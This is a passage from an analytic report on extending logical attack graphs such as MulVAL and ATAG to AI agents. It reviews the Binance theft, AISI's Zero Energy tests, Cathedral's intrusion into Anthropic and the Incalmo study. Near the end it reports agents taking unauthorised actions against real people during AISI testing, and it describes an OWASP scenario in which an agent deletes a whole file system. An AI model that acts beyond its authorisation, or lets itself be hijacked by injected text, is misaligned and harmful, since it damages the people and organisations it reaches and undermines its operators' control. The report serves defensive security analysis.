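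Neither product appears to use Datalog. According to SpecterOps' *Can I define my own icons in OpenGraph?*, users query BloodHound in Cypher, a language for graph databases. Users query Microsoft's graph in Kusto Query Language, but Microsoft's query instructions don't cover how Defender generates its attack paths.

BloodHound's path search follows only relationship types that a developer has marked as crossable by an attacker, so each link must be enough by itself to take the attacker to the next node. A Datalog rule can require several facts at once, but in a link-by-link search someone has to check the combination before adding the link, as SpecterOps does with the agent's credentials.

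### Why MulVAL's facts and ATAG's do not join

Because ATAG extends MulVAL, an analyst might expect to load the facts about a company's agents and machines into one program. But three central names have different meanings:

| Name | In MulVAL | In ATAG |
|---|---|---|
| `execCode` | The attacker can run code on a machine | An agent has a certain tool |
| `hacl` | The network lets one machine contact another | One agent passes data to another |
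| `vulExists` | A program on a machine has a flaw | A known attack works on a language model |

Datalog matches statements by their name and number of arguments, so the engine can't detect a difference in meaning. The first version of MulVAL gave `execCode` three arguments: the attacker, the machine and the user account. Later rules leave out the attacker, as in the `execCode(H, root)` of *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*. That leaves two arguments, the same number as in ATAG. The two versions of `hacl` both have four. Without the attacker, MulVAL's multi-hop rule reads:

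```
netAccess(Target, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(Host, User),
    hacl(Host, Target, Protocol, Port).
```

Suppose an analyst calls both an agent and its machine `mailBot`, and enters these facts:

```
execCode(mailBot, readMail).
hacl(mailBot, database, tcp, 5432).
```

The first fact, from ATAG, means that the agent can read mail. The second, from MulVAL, means that the machine may contact the database. Together they satisfy the multi-hop rule, with `readMail` where the rule expects a user account. The program then derives that the attacker can send traffic to the database, even though no attack has taken place. It would treat every agent with a tool as a machine that the attacker already controls.

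Mixing different versions of `vulExists` is likely to leave attack paths out of the graph. Gandhi and colleagues explain MulVAL with a three-argument version, for the machine, the flaw and the program, but their own version in ATAG has five arguments and ends with the attack's impact and severity. The supply-chain extension also uses five arguments, but its version ends with terms such as `remoteExploit` and `privEscalation`. A rule that requires these terms will never match an ATAG fact, and the mismatch produces no error message.

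Different names would prevent these errors but wouldn't connect the two graphs. ATAG's printed rules lead only from one agent to another, and MulVAL's original rules lead between machines, accounts and files. Neither set has a rule for what an attacker gains on a machine by misdirecting an agent that runs there, or for what happens to an agent when an attacker takes over its machine.

### Containers and software packages

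Other extensions cover parts of an agent's surroundings. Companies often run software in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs and partly isolate it from other programs on the same machine. CORAL, published in 2025, extends MulVAL to the risks of containers. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* notes that CORAL doesn't capture all the ways to tamper with software before it reaches its users.

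The supply-chain extension is meant to fill this gap. One of its motivating examples is the 2023 attack on 3CX, a maker of telephone software. Attackers planted a backdoor in X_Trader, another company's program. A 3CX employee installed X_Trader on a personal computer, and the attackers used the employee's remote connection to get into 3CX's network. They then put malicious code into 3CX's software, which 3CX shipped to customers with a valid digital signature.

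To trace such attacks, the extension adds facts about which components and tools went into each program, where it was built and where it runs. A program inherits the known flaws of its components, even through any number of intermediate programs. This can reveal flaws that a scanner misses. If a developer compiles a vulnerable version of the encryption library OpenSSL into a larger program, a simple scan may not recognise the library inside.

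Malicious software needs different rules because it can act without anyone exploiting a flaw. Under one rule, a machine is compromised if malicious software runs on it. If the machine also stores a signing key, the key is compromised too, and the extension treats all software that depends on the key as malicious. This is a deliberate worst-case assumption, since some of that software may date from before the break-in.

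Unlike ATAG, this extension is compatible with MulVAL's vocabulary. It converts inherited flaws into `vulExists` facts about machines, which MulVAL's ordinary rules can use. If those rules derive that an attacker has full control of a machine, the extension identifies which software built there can no longer be trusted.

If an agent's connector contains malicious code, the extension can derive that the agent's machine is compromised. Another rule extends the compromise to everyone with an account on that machine. But the extension has no facts for models, instructions or tools, so it can't derive what the agent would do next. Its timings on generated networks also don't show whether real attacks follow the paths it predicts.

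### What OWASP's risk scores could supply

To include agents, an analyst would also need information about their weaknesses. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a system for scoring these called AIVSS. Version 0.8 lists ten core risks in order of severity, as judged by experts, starting with tool misuse and access control violations. AIVSS takes a flaw's ordinary rating under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and adjusts it for the current threat, existing protections and ten factors that can make a flaw more dangerous in an agent.

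Such scores could help rank the weaknesses in a graph. The adjustment for protections might also suit guardrails that work only some of the time, since ATAG can only record them as present or missing. The underlying scoring system rates whether an attack works across a network and what privileges it requires, much as the ICAT database did for MulVAL in 2005.

An interaction rule must specify what an attacker gains, and a single score doesn't provide that information. The score also isn't a probability, so an analyst can't multiply scores along a path. OWASP itself cautions about the difference between ranks and measured quantities. It also says its ten risks overlap, so an analyst who turned each one into a separate fact might count the same weakness several times.

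The facts about a particular company would have to come from elsewhere. OWASP lists the lack of a complete inventory of agents' tools and permissions as a risk, and a company without that inventory couldn't write the input facts.

Some of OWASP's example scenarios are closer to the input an attack graph requires. In one, connectors that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to tools, accept connections from anyone on the local network. MulVAL can already represent this as a service that other machines can reach. In another, an agent with high privileges receives a request to clear a cache but deletes the whole file system. The agent uses valid commands and its own permissions, so a search for known software flaws would not detect this risk.

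### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about 6.3 billion dollars from the exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group and that North Korea denied it. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives a detailed account based on Binance's own report, which calls three of the engineers A, B and C. The last column of the table compares each step with what the published models can express:

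| Date | Step | Could an attack graph record it? |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A clicks on a malicious advertisement and downloads a tampered program | Yes, as malicious software on A's computer |
| June | Binance replaces the computer and credentials, but the attackers have learned the roles of A and A's colleagues | The replacement, but not what the attackers learned |
| September | The attackers pose as an employer and interview engineer B | No |
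| September | B downloads a coding test, and hidden code takes over B's work computer | Yes, as malicious software on B's computer |
| 20 October | From B's computer, the attackers use an internal AI tool to take over the computers of A and C | Only with facts about the tool's permissions and a rule for its misuse |
| By 29 October | The attackers find a token on A's computer that lets its holder deploy containers | Yes, as a credential stored on a machine |
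| 29 October | From C's computer, the attackers use A's credentials to deploy a container and run a script against the service that signs transfers | Yes, with facts about what the token permits |

A "yes" means only that similar facts and rules exist. The supply-chain extension, for example, covers signing keys on a compromised machine but not deployment tokens. Nobody appears to have published an attack graph of Binance's network from before the theft, so it is unknown whether one would have shown the path. The necessary facts might also have been unavailable. Binance described the malware on B's computer as "zero-day" (previously unknown), and B's security software failed to detect it.

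MulVAL can't represent how a fake employer gains an engineer's trust. An analyst can only mark B as `incompetent` or assume that the attacker already controls B's computer. Either option lets the analyst work out what an intruder on one developer's computer could reach. Binance couldn't have learned from either that B was a likely target, even though B was looking for a job on a public platform and had a profile that named Binance as the employer.

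An attack graph would have had a similar gap after the June break-in. Once Binance had replaced A's computer and credentials, an updated graph would correctly have shown that the attackers had lost their access, but not that they still knew who worked on the wallets. They returned to A's new computer in October.

The AI tool is the hardest step to assess, because the published accounts don't explain how the attackers misused it. They may have used prompt injection, or the tool may have had permission to run commands on engineers' computers and carried out a request from B's account. In the second case, a permission graph like BloodHound's would be a better model, provided it included Binance's own tool. ATAG's facts could describe the tool as an agent but not the computers it reached.

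Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this step was the only new one. The rest used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and a deployment permission that was too broad. Cybore sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in such attacks, but Binance's account fits his description. If the tool was the only connection from B's computer to those of A and C, a graph containing only ordinary machines and accounts would have stopped at B.

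Segal advises running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine. The supply-chain extension can represent a similar precaution for machines that build software, which is to isolate the environment so that malicious code can't spread unless a flaw lets it escape. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, and withdrawn the engineers' old credentials and tokens.

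## Representing AI agents as attackers

An analyst can use the same MulVAL graph for a human intruder and an AI agent, but the method makes four assumptions about attackers:

- The analyst knows where the attacker starts, which is usually the internet.
- The attacker uses only flaws recorded in the input.
- The attacker never loses an ability already gained (monotonicity).
- The attacker has unlimited time and money, so an attack that takes a year is as possible as one that takes a minute.

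Recent tests of AI agents are relevant to all four. They show what such attackers can do, but not how often MulVAL would predict their attacks correctly, because none of the tests compared an agent's attacks with an attack graph's predictions.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the strongest results. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. An earlier AISI network contained a weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new network has no planted route and has stronger security controls.

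*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration. The agents started with network access but no credentials. Their only goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no hints about how to do it.

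| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%, since the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 74%. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes AISI's view that the older GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if given more time or different prompting.

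The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. With safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The machines in Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A set-up error also gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended.

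The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That left an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through. AISI nevertheless regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do.

### Where the attacker starts

AISI had meant the agents to begin outside the company and take over its outer machines first, but a router error let them contact protected internal services straight away. An attack graph based on the network's design would have had the correct starting point but the wrong permitted connections, and included a step that the agents could skip. For the next version of the network, AISI plans separate tests, one starting from outside and the other from an existing foothold.

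A company's suppliers give attackers more places to start. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. Even an analyst who places the attacker on the internet could miss such a route if the company's scanner doesn't examine a supplier's software.

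Cathedral says its agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude.

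The companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme for outsiders who look for flaws. Cathedral says it followed research standards.

Unlike AISI's test, this case involved a real company. It is good evidence that agents can find a way into a company's systems within hours, but a single intrusion is weak evidence of how often they would. Cathedral also has a commercial interest in a striking result.

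### Flaws that nobody has recorded

In the 2012 exercise, the scanner missed known flaws. An AI agent may also find flaws that nobody knew about. In Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures the discovery of unknown flaws more directly, in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". The difficulty ratings are only a rough guide, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

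MulVAL's test with invented flaws is a partial answer. In the version that Ou and colleagues published in 2005, the analyst describes an invented flaw in a fact such as this one:

```
bugHyp(webServer, httpd, remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

Two more rules turn a hypothetical flaw into the usual facts about a flaw's existence and effect, so MulVAL's attack rules can use it like any recorded flaw. If no combination of $k$ flawed programs leads to a violation of the access policy, the network can withstand any $k$ such flaws.

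With $n$ kinds of program, the number of combinations is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

The table extends Ou and colleagues' timings for 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program to combinations of three and four flaws, on the assumption that each combination takes as long as a pair did.

| Flawed programs | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 seconds (measured) |
| 2 | 190 | 273 seconds (measured) |
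| 3 | 1,140 | About 27 minutes |
| 4 | 4,845 | Almost 2 hours |

The extrapolated times may be too low, because each pair took 1.4 seconds while each single flaw took only 0.6. But the team used a 2005 computer, and an administrator can run the analysis overnight. The number of programs matters more, since 100 programs instead of 20 would mean 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

Many combinations of flaws add no information because, under monotonicity, another flaw never removes an attack. If a flaw in the web server program alone breaks the policy, all 19 pairs that include this program break it too. Pairs are informative when neither flaw breaks the policy by itself.

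The test is severe in that the program Ou and colleagues print puts an invented flaw on every machine that runs the affected software and lets the attacker use it in every way that MulVAL's rules allow. The printed rule for a flaw's effect also mistakenly omits which flaw it applies to, so a single invented remote flaw would make every recorded flaw remotely exploitable too. An analyst would need to correct this rule before trusting the results for a network that already has recorded flaws.

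In other respects the test is too lenient. It covers only programs on the analyst's list and only the kinds of attack for which MulVAL has rules. If an agent devises a technique that abuses a legitimate feature, no hypothetical software flaw represents it. The analysis also does not estimate how many unknown flaws an attacker is likely to have. Assuming two may have seemed cautious in 2005, but an attacker that can search for flaws during the intrusion might find more, and nobody appears to have measured how many.

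### Planning an attack and keeping access

Attackers who exploit only known flaws can also get far by combining them well. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) studied why earlier agents failed to do this in networks with many machines. In the best earlier system, between 47% and 90% of the agent's commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. The agent also got many relevant steps wrong and could not reliably control the machines it captured.

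A monotonic graph would have overestimated such an agent, because it treats every captured machine as permanently available. Incalmo addresses these failures by separating planning from execution. A language model chooses among five broad kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carry them out. Three other programs maintain control of captured machines, store what the agent has learned about the network, and search for possible routes.

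Singer and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts at each. They counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one important machine or set of data in any of the five attempts.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Incalmo | Succeeded in 37 of 40 networks |
| Best earlier system, with the same model | Succeeded in 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo without the broad tasks | Failed in all 10 networks tested, with each of ten models |
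| Incalmo without the planner's access to stored facts and routes | Succeeded in 1 to 5 fewer of the 10 networks, depending on the model |

Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts in 28 of the networks, but it obtained every target in only 9. In some attempts the model stopped after obtaining one target, although it could have queried for more routes. An attacker may therefore leave an open attack path unused even when its software can identify that path.

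Incalmo searches for routes using an attack graph that, unlike MulVAL's, contains only what the agent has discovered so far and changes as the agent learns more. Singer and colleagues point out that existing tools assume complete knowledge of the network in advance, as a defender might have. Incalmo's search tries every route by brute force, which the team found fast enough for networks with hundreds of nodes.

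In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter describe Incalmo's planning as done by a language model and consider it an open question whether logical attack graphs would help agents as much. The results don't show how much Incalmo's own graph helps, because Singer and colleagues removed the planner's access to the graph and to the stored facts at the same time. The loss of either could explain the difference.

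The Incalmo paper used models from 2024 and 2025. The Astra models built some of their own tools, so they may need less of Incalmo's help. However, AISI used different networks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Neither test shows whether an agent can keep its access when defenders respond, because Singer and colleagues and AISI both tested networks without defenders, apart from the automated protection in AISI's test. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it closed the access the same day. Cathedral's agents therefore lost their access, a loss that a monotonic graph can't represent, but they had already read the data.

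### Time and money

Unlike Phillips and Swiler's 1998 design, MulVAL has no attacker profile or costs, so its graph is the same whatever the attacker's budget. Costs now vary widely even among AI agents. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of a fixed-length test on one of AISI's simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for the same amount of text, but a cheaper model may need more attempts or never succeed.

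Agents can also work on an attack for longer. AISI measures the length of a security task by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months.

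Some attack paths once counted as MulVAL's false positives might lead to real intrusions when attackers are cheaper and more persistent. The teams in the 2012 exercise had only two days and rarely tried MulVAL's paths, but an AI agent with more time could try them all. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have repeated an old accuracy test with AI agents.

Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

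$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 99% in five hundred. A team that tests the attack once will almost certainly see it fail and record it as a false positive, even though an agent that tries five hundred times will almost certainly get in.

Cost also affects which attacks are worth attempting. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of yielding data worth $20,000 to a criminal, so it is worth $1,000 on average. A criminal who paid a human team $10,000 to carry it out would lose money on average. An agent run at $168, AISI's median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would be profitable, though that figure covers only the use of the model.

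Persistence doesn't help if the graph misrepresents the network. If a firewall blocks a connection that the input lists as permitted, the attack fails every time. Attacks on the fully protected program that Sammartino and Pasquini attacked 100 times without success may also always fail. Repeated attempts may also all fail for the same reason, and then the formula overstates how much persistence helps.

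Defenders limit persistence too. Suppose each attempt also has a probability $d$ of triggering a response that ends the attack, whether or not the attempt succeeds. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds without being stopped with probability

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p+d-pd}.$$

If $p$ and $d$ are both 1%, the attacker's chance of success is about 50%. If $d$ is 10%, it falls to 8%. Without defenders, the same attacker would eventually succeed. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a success rate measured without active defenders can't simply be applied to a monitored network.

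The inference matters most for paths an administrator dismissed as unrealistic. A path dismissed only because it seemed too tedious for a human intruder may deserve another look.

### The organisation's own agent as the attacker

A company's own agent can also become the attacker if an outsider hijacks it, if it makes a mistake, or if it pursues its task in a way nobody authorised. Such an agent starts inside the network with a valid account. Binance's attackers, for example, worked through one of the company's own AI tools.

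MulVAL can in principle represent a hostile insider, because its attack rules apply to anyone whom the input labels `malicious`. In the 2005 examples, Ou and colleagues gave this label only to an outsider, but an analyst can also give it to an employee or to an agent with an account. ATAG's two case studies both begin with text that somebody else puts into the application, so neither covers an agent that turns harmful without such text.

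The label can change which repairs are urgent. If one of the trusted accounts at Princeton had belonged to an agent that reads emails from outsiders, the kernel flaws the administrators left unpatched would have needed attention.

MulVAL's policy check would miss much of the harm an agent could do with authorized access. If the policy lets an agent change customer records and the agent corrupts them, MulVAL reports no violation. An analyst could remove the permission from the policy to reveal the danger, but MulVAL would then report the agent's ordinary work as a violation too.

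The AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that agents sometimes attack without authorisation. In July 2026 it tested seven models on a security challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, in configurations that aren't commercially available.

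AISI also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Neither this result nor the July one gives the probability of an attack by an agent that answers emails or pays invoices. In the July test, AISI had asked the agents to solve a hacking challenge, and it advises caution in interpreting the incident.

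Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

An attack graph could help a company apply the first part of this proposal by showing what a hostile agent could reach from its account. The second part is harder to represent because MulVAL's facts don't include time. A company that can stop its agent within a minute gets the same monotonic graph as one that can't stop it at all, even though the first company's agent would have less time to do damage.

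No published attack graph appears to start from a company's own agent and follow it through the accounts, machines and other agents it can use. None appears to distinguish an agent that an outsider has hijacked from one that acts harmfully by itself, even though filtering incoming text might prevent a hijacking but would not stop an agent that acts harmfully by itself. The published graphs also leave out what the agent learns along the way, how much it can spend, and whether anyone notices in time to stop it.
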